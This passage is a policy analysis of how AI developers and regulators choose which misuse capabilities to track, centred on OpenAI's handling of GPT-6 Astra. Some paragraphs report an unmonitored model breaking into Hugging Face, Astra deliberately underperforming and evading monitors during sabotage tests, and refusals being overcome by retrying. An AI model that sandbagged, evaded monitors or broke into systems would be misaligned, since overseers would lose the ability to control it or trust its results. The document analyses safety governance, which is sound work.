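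- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to recognise phishing and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer couldn't trust the stolen ones.

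The main argument for adapting to a capability instead of restricting it is that restrictions on models become less practical as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to small firms and even private individuals. Adaptation also preserves a capability's legitimate uses, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology would hamper students and doctors as well as terrorists.

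The argument is convincing for capabilities that will spread anyway, but adaptation takes time. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after the dangers were widely understood. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions and recommend releasing powerful models in stages so that others have time to prepare. Evidence about which measures work is also scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested, although plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature. A developer should therefore lower a capability's rank only for defences that are already in place and have had some success, and not for proposed ones such as a screening law that may pass next year.

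### Who can see a misuse

Detection needs a separate judgement because the people who could notice a misuse each see a different part of it.

| Observer | What they see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, answers and patterns across an account's history | What the user does with the answer |
| Mail provider or social platform | Messages and posts, and how widely they spread | How the sender made them, especially without a watermark |
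| Bank | A payment, its recipient and the customer's usual habits | The weeks of conversation that led to it |
| DNA synthesis company | The customer and the sequence ordered | What advice the customer had, or what they plan to do |
| Nobody | | Work with a downloaded model on a private computer, until it has some outside effect |

A model provider's logs are most useful for spotting repeated behaviour. An account that writes thousands of friendly messages to strangers in the names of fifty different people is suspicious, even though a single request for such a message is not. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell recommend judging users on many outputs, and investigating or limiting those who repeatedly produce suspicious material. Logs can also help the police trace an offender later. They work less well when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, or when the same request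 is normal professional work, such as a security engineer's search for software flaws.

Misuse is easier to detect when offenders don't know the detection methods. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claim that its monitoring would catch a given misuse. A developer that wants to rank a capability lower because it can detect misuse should at least let independent testers try to evade the monitoring.

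A bank or a DNA company sees less than the model provider but often sees the decisive step. If a customer suddenly sends their savings to a new account, the bank has reason to call them, whichever model wrote the messages that persuaded them, and may still be able to stop the payment. The model provider saw only affectionate messages. Each company has only part of the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues report that limited information sharing between the companies involved makes it difficult to determine which risks are most serious. More sharing would help, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of innocent customers.

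For each capability on its list, a developer can record who would notice misuse first and whether they could still prevent the harm. With fraud, the first person to notice is fairly likely to be able to prevent it. That is much less likely with an image that someone makes at home and sends through an encrypted app, because the first person to notice may be the victim.

### How open weights change the answer

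Releasing a model's weights removes many of the developer's barriers to misuse, so the ranking of dangerous capabilities depends much more on barriers that others maintain. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) identifies five current practices: filtering training data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Monitoring and access control stop working once people can run the model on their own machines. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but users can often undo them with a little more training. That leaves data filtering and evaluation, which the developer has to finish before release.

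A licence that forbids harmful use does little to prevent it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models had been put to Chinese military use despite an explicit ban in the licence. The developer also can't recall an open-weight model if it turns out to be harmful. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month.

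Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do it and publish the result for everyone else, including novices. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their framework, written by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, also includes society's resilience in the threshold. A model crosses the threshold when its capability, likely attackers and conditions of use together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in one year and not in another.

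The framework combines outside defences with capability in a sensible way, but it relies on an overall judgement and gives no formula, so a developer who wants to publish a model could just assume that society is resilient. Z.AI itself has a commercial interest in releasing open models.

Open release doesn't raise every capability's rank by the same amount. These are rough judgements based on which barriers remain:

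| Capability | Barriers that remain after open release | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tailored phishing emails | Mail filters and bank checks | Small, as the main barriers were never the developer's |
| Making sexual images of real people | Mostly takedown after publication | Large, as the developer's filter acted before the harm |
| Helping to make a pandemic pathogen | Materials, laboratory skill and DNA screening | Large, as nobody could reverse a failure |
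| Finding flaws in software | Repairs by the software's makers | Depends on whether they finish before attackers start |

Keeping a model closed only delays this problem, because open models soon gain similar capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with earlier closed ones on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the work, and one model that sometimes refused a task would do it after a few more attempts. Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model in a joint British and American test, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards didn't block offensive cyber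 work either.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A developer that restricts a closed model's hacking ability therefore gives them several months, and should ask what banks, hospitals and software companies can realistically do in that time.

### Whether to count defensive uses

Attackers and defenders can both use some capabilities, such as finding software flaws. Researchers call the question of which side gains more the offence-defence balance. If defenders gain more, restricting the capability could increase total harm.

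Project Glasswing provides the best evidence so far that defenders can benefit from early access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, but did not release it to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

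That fall is less encouraging than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, and later 14 of 2,500, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56% even though they exploit just as many. The firmer finding is that publishing so many more flaws didn't lead to more exploitation, which had been a worry. Anthropic chose the firms, though, so they may differ from others in ways that affect the result.

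Glasswing supports giving defenders early access rather than releasing a model to everyone. A separate argument for open release is that restrictions can hinder legitimate users more than attackers. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, cybersecurity safeguards stopped the company's preferred closed model from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

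*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument mathematically. When a developer withholds a capability, skilled attackers may steal it, copy it or find a foreign substitute, and ordinary defenders may take longer to obtain it or a substitute. In the baseline case, this takes attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After one year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have the capability or a substitute. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

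Gains to opportunistic attackers could outweigh that advantage. In the same calculation, these attackers would gain nearly the full 100 points because they have almost no other way to get the capability. Commey finds that any of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, can be best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumptions, so the model shows what to measure but not which policy to choose.

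There are good reasons not to give defensive uses full credit. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that AI will help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that defensive benefits also go mainly to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems. A small hospital may be unable to do any of these. The balance looks even worse in biology, because a software company can release a fix overnight but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast.

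A defensive use should therefore count only if the defenders will have the model and can act on its findings before attackers catch up. By a rough calculation from Commey's assumptions, defenders with six months of exclusive access have a 74% chance of putting protections in place before attackers find a substitute or the model is released publicly, if the work takes them three months on average. If it takes a year on average, the chance is 32%.

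## How AI developers select capabilities and decide on release

A developer that has studied uplift, likely attackers and outside defences still needs a rule for choosing which capabilities to track. The largest developers publish their rules. They mostly set conditions that a risk either meets or doesn't, write thresholds for the capabilities whose risks meet them, and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold. None of them adds up scores as the UCL workshop did.

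### OpenAI's five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria, and the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
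- Net new: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three areas met OpenAI's selection criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, where the main concern is losing control of AI. OpenAI tests for these capabilities before each major release and sets two thresholds for each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and for misuse risks it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known threat. It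 reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human involvement.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, setting a score for each in advance that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The indicative score is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4%. When a model exceeds the indicative score, staff can still request slower, more realistic tests before deciding whether it has reached the threshold.

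Some capabilities that fail the criteria go into "research categories". OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these, but they have no High or Critical thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025, and it prioritises research on nuclear risks because it expects them to be much more severe than radiological ones. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody outside government can study the subject properly, and a weapon also needs material that a model can't supply. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. The move is a reasonable use of testers' time, but it means a capability can be missing from the tracked list because it is hard to measure, even if it is dangerous.

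The five criteria work like the floors described earlier, so the result depends heavily on where each one lies.

Measuring against the fixed 2021 baseline reveals a cumulative rise in risk that comparisons with the last model can hide. But this gets harder every year, because hardly anybody now works with only the tools of 2021.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. The Critical level for persuasion described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

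OpenAI's two reasons were that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm, and that many of its problems needed a response from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other ways OpenAI would deal with it: rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't go through the five criteria one by one. Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, and experiments can measure at least some of it. It does worse on severity, because an influence campaign seldom kills anyone directly, and on speed, because a campaign takes weeks and others can expose it in that time. But a campaign that changed the result of an election would be very hard to remedy.

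The argument about society is that other people can stop the harm. That can justify a lower rank if their defences already work, but OpenAI was relying on defences that were still being developed: an industry standard for recording where digital content came from, and bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a societal response but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Mowshowitz also quoted a recommendation from o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to make persuasion at least a research category. That is the better criticism, because nuclear weapons also failed the criteria and OpenAI kept working on how to measure them.

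In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, reintroduced "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risks. The other three have tiers that describe what a model can do at each level, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI did not change the Preparedness Framework, which it still described as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

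### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names dangerous capabilities but doesn't give a checklist for choosing them. For biological and chemical weapons, it has distinguished between helping people with basic technical training make known weapons and helping expert teams make new and far more destructive ones. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model gave the first kind of help. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces regular Risk Reports. Anthropic revised its biological and chemical threshold in the August 2026 report.

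A developer can also act on a capability that its policy doesn't cover, so the published list doesn't fully show what the company will hold back. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm if nobody added safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Both companies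 were looking for severe harm, so they differed in how they judged the evidence and how narrowly they defined the category.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 begins with a list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent. It describes scenarios that could lead to each, and Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. The outcomes have to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework informed its own criteria, to which the main addition is "measurable". Unlike OpenAI's, Meta's list included widespread economic damage from scams that AI runs from start to finish, such as romance baiting. An analyst who starts from large financial losses is more likely to think of fraud than one who starts from "cybersecurity" as a capability and thinks of break-ins.

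Holden Karnofsky proposed criteria not specific to any company in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, December 2024). A tripwire capability is one that should make a developer add protections before going further. Karnofsky looked for capabilities with a plausible threat model and very high potential damage, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Each capability should also be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and it should be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky also wanted cases where adequate protections would be difficult, since developers can adopt easy ones without waiting for a tripwire.

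| Selection criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible path to harm | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Named |
| Very large harm | Named | Implied | Named | Named | Named |
| Possible to test | Named | Implied | Implied | Partly | Named |
| Beyond existing tools | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Immediate or beyond remedy | Named | – | – | Named | – |
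| Might arrive soon | – | – | – | – | Named |
| Hard to prevent | Only as lack of a remedy | – | – | Only as lack of a remedy | Partly |
| Hard to detect | – | – | – | – | – |
| Profitable for the offender | – | – | – | – | – |

Developers' rules hardly mention prevention, detection or profit, which carried half or more of the weight in the UCL scores, and none covers what an offender would gain. OpenAI's description of nuclear risk does mention a threat that develops "while remaining undetected", and monitoring is one of its main safeguards. The "net new" criterion covers harms that were previously too expensive, which is close to a test of whether an attack has become worth attempting.

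Leaving out profit matters little for biological weapons, because the few people who want to use them aren't looking for income, but it matters a great deal for crimes that become common as soon as they are profitable. Leaving out detection is more surprising, because detection often determines whether anyone can still prevent the harm.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is the fullest public example of these rules in use. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

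| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week pause and says that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
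| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases Astra, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted |

OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of tests and expert assessments had been enough to raise the possibility of such capabilities, and it acted before it had proof. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe, which is right when nobody can reverse the harm. The drawback is that better tests will often show that the alarm was false, though in Astra's case they confirmed it.

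The pauses were partial. They covered reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) and any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. Smaller training runs continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. It is unclear how much the framework contributed to the pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. A developer without a framework might well have stopped to secure its systems after such an incident.

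OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an expensive new monitoring system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning available to them. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops a real intrusion, which is a long time given how fast models work.

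Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity, so the total increase depends on how much the company monitors. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that applies stricter controls only to models judged dangerous has this weakness, because someone has to judge the model correctly before it is tested.

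### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI learned least from some of Astra's highest scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

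The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. On another set of 22 targets resembling OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one.

The most relevant evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. It broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12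 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. At the same price per token, each success would cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

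It is debatable whether this amounts to success against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI's own experts had shown success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular had seen none at the highest level of protection. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI applied the label anyway, which is some evidence that a developer can interpret its own threshold against its commercial interest. But the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and another company, or OpenAI in a harder year, could read it the other way.

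### Deciding that the safeguards were enough

A Critical finding doesn't forbid release, but OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from criminals using the model and from the model acting without permission. For misuse, it considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each scenario, it asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort attackers need, which is the same reasoning as in a crime script.

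Astra's training is one layer of protection. In tests with requests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of those for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Training would not be enough alone. Real attempts aren't independent, but if they were, and each had an 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Separate classifiers therefore check what passes between the user and the model, accounts that look risky get stricter rules, and monitors look for harmful work spread over several conversations.

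OpenAI also restricted access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported before the launch that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions, and that a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend them to more defenders. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that everyone else could use the model for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would at first be more restrictive than it intended and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity.

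This arrangement is consistent with the argument for giving defenders early access. It also treats the hacking ability separately from the rest of the model, so OpenAI could sell a general-purpose assistant without giving every customer a tool for breaking into computers. However, it depends on keeping other customers from using the hacking ability and on OpenAI choosing the right people for the programme. OpenAI lists stolen accounts of trusted users among the threats.

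However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over the reasoning it writes down. When told to do badly on a test, it could do so without detection, and when told to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra respected security limits better than Sol. But monitoring was part of the case that the release was safe, so Astra's ability to evade it weakens both that case and the test results.

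OpenAI's leadership made the decision on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company staff. OpenAI published only a summary of the reasoning because the full report contains details that would help attackers. Outsiders can check that the company considered the right questions, but not whether its answers were good enough.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI itself said that day that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards in training and in release, and to reflect what future models could do.

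The new version does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The post proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and arranges safeguards in three stages: research, internal use, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training without an internet connection, an automatic stop if monitors find that a model has reached the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of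 an order.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI mainly had to decide whether to release a High model. In the newer posts, it considers whether to continue training one, which makes sense when a model can do damage before any customer has used it. The changes so far affect how OpenAI handles a capability after selecting it. The posts don't revise the five selection criteria, and nothing in them suggests that persuasion or fraud will be added to the list.

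The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. It also wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The framework's appendix describes safeguards for High models, so the company had to work out the Critical standard during those weeks in August, and it described the result in blog posts and the system card. It then announced that Astra was Critical on the same day that it announced the safeguards were sufficient. Because OpenAI never declared a model Critical while it still lacked the safeguards, the promised halt never formally applied.

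OpenAI can fairly say that it tightened security from the day it suspected the problem, which is better than waiting for a formal finding. But it had not set in advance the standard that the safeguards had to meet, which was the hardest part of the Astra decision. Thresholds and their consequences are fixed in advance so that a company doesn't have to decide under pressure, with a finished model ready to sell.

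### Fraud and sexual images below the bar

Critics of a severity filter object that it leaves out the misuses people are most likely to suffer, and fraud is an example that supports their objection. Cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 totalled $17.7 billion, which would have to grow more than tenfold to reach the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Worldwide losses are higher, but AI causes only part of them.

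A lower threshold can still exclude serious harms. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower one: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fraud still doesn't meet it, because fraud consists of a very large number of small incidents. A million thefts of $1,000 each add up to $1 billion, but no single theft comes close. Sexual images of real people fit either definition even less well, because neither deaths nor dollars measure the harm to the victim.

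OpenAI replies that the framework is only one part of its safety work, which also covers many lesser harms. It set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. This is a sound reason to have a separate list, because a team responsible for both pandemics and fake receipts would probably spend most of its time on the receipts, which come up every day.

OpenAI does test for some of the lesser harms. The system card reports results on difficult conversations from real use, including on self-harm, violence and sexual content, and OpenAI found that Astra acted more safely than Sol when users asked the models to commit fraud as agents. Usage policies also give the company grounds to close an account. But these tests measure how a model responds to a bad request, not how much it helps an offender whose request looks innocent. The interviews with romance-baiting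 insiders showed that fraudsters seldom need to ask for anything that sounds criminal, so most of their requests would presumably pass any policy check.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the company can't release a model that reaches High in biology until it has approved the model's safeguards, but no level of skill at romance scams would delay a release.

How well usage policies work depends on the type of misuse and on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a rule against sexual images of real people can work fairly well, because the purpose is usually clear from the request and a filter can block it before any harm occurs. The same rule in the licence of an open-weight model has almost no effect. Usage policies are weak against fraud in both cases, though banks and email providers may stop some of the fraud that the policies miss.

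Meta's inclusion of large-scale scams suggests a way to fix the filter. A developer can apply the severity test to the total harm a capability might cause in a year, as well as to the worst single event. Fraud might then qualify, at least for a model that could run whole scams alone. For harms that money and deaths don't measure, a developer could keep a second list with its own tests and state which results would delay a release.

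### Companies that set their own bar

A broader objection is that the same company writes the criteria, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether it has passed. In its 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the second version clearly better than the first but still underspecified. The reviewer thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment because OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

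OpenAI used four main biological tests for Critical capability on Astra, which did not cross the threshold on any of them. On one, which asks a model to predict how small changes affect a human protein, Astra's best score was 0.40 and the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary, and for three of the tests it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. That is a reasonable way to start when nobody knows the right number. But if the next model scores 0.61, OpenAI will have to decide whether the model is dangerous or the threshold was too low, and it will have a commercial interest in deciding that the threshold was too low.

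Competition also puts pressure on safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to reduce its own. It must first confirm what has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. There is some logic to this, since a safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. But if each company only has to be a little better than the worst, standards can gradually fall a long way. Anthropic addresses the same problem by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, since a company that holds back alone may lose business without making the world much safer.

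The people who apply the rules also work for the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders could not easily check which account was right, even though the team's work was central to the Astra decision then under way.

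The defence of self-set rules is that they affected what OpenAI did. The company published its suspicion about Astra before it had to, accepted delays and higher costs, brought in an outside tester and published the results even where they didn't support its own conclusion, and restricted a product it could have sold more widely. A written threshold made it easier to demand these steps, because journalists and employees could compare the company's actions with its words. The same comparison lets critics see that OpenAI was late with the update it had expected to publish before it had a Critical model.

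A public promise mostly restrains a company that cares about its reputation, and only where the promise is specific. OpenAI described a Critical model specifically enough that it had to make a decision about Astra, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" was too vague for outsiders to say that the decision was wrong.

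## How governments and regulators set priorities

OpenAI wrote its own five criteria and judged for itself whether Astra was Critical. Laws in Europe and the United States now limit that freedom by specifying harms that developers must consider, but they mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Some rules name the harms, some set a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage, and some require companies to search for risks in a particular way.

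### Which models the rules cover

Legislators first exclude most models by setting a threshold for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Californian law sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but none of the Californian law's rules.

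California also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Legislators like computing power as a test because a company knows the figure before anyone has evaluated the model. But it is a rough guide to danger. Specialised biological design tools usually take much less computing power to train than a leading chatbot, so a tool that RAND rated "red" could easily fall outside both laws. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the computing threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users, but a tool that only designs proteins isn't general-purpose.

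### Europe's four named risks

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is too broad to give testers much idea where to start, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. The experts who led the safety chapter describe the code, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act.

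The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

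For weapons and cyberattacks, a signatory must consider whether the model would significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they could do. The wording covers both a novice who gains a basic ability and an expert who gains a better one. The largest developers also make this distinction in their biological thresholds.

### Europe's procedure for finding other risks

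Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. They first list candidates under the Act's five headings, from public health to society as a whole. They draw on research, knowledge of their own and similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. The code's examples include threats to economic security and democratic processes, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent.

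Next, the company examines what each candidate risk is like and where it comes from. Three characteristics are essential and match the Act's definition: the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale. Six others count in favour of treating a risk as systemic:

- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
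- It happens quickly, perhaps too quickly for anyone to respond.
- It sets off further harms.
- Nobody can easily reverse it.
- A few people or events could cause disproportionate damage.

OpenAI's criteria also include speed and irreversibility, and a risk must be either immediate or impossible to remedy to qualify. In the code, these factors only add weight, so a slow harm can still qualify if it reaches enough people. The code also lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk, which gives companies a reason to study attackers' incentives that most developers' published criteria don't give them.

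For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate as a risk matrix, although Cox found that matrices work worst when severe hazards are rare. The code calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception makes sense for a model that fails even easy versions of a task, though developers need to check that the failure isn't just due to weak elicitation.

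The company then defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. The EU determines much of what a company must examine, but the company proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable. CSET called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models, and thought it might influence practice in other countries.

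### What the Commission can enforce

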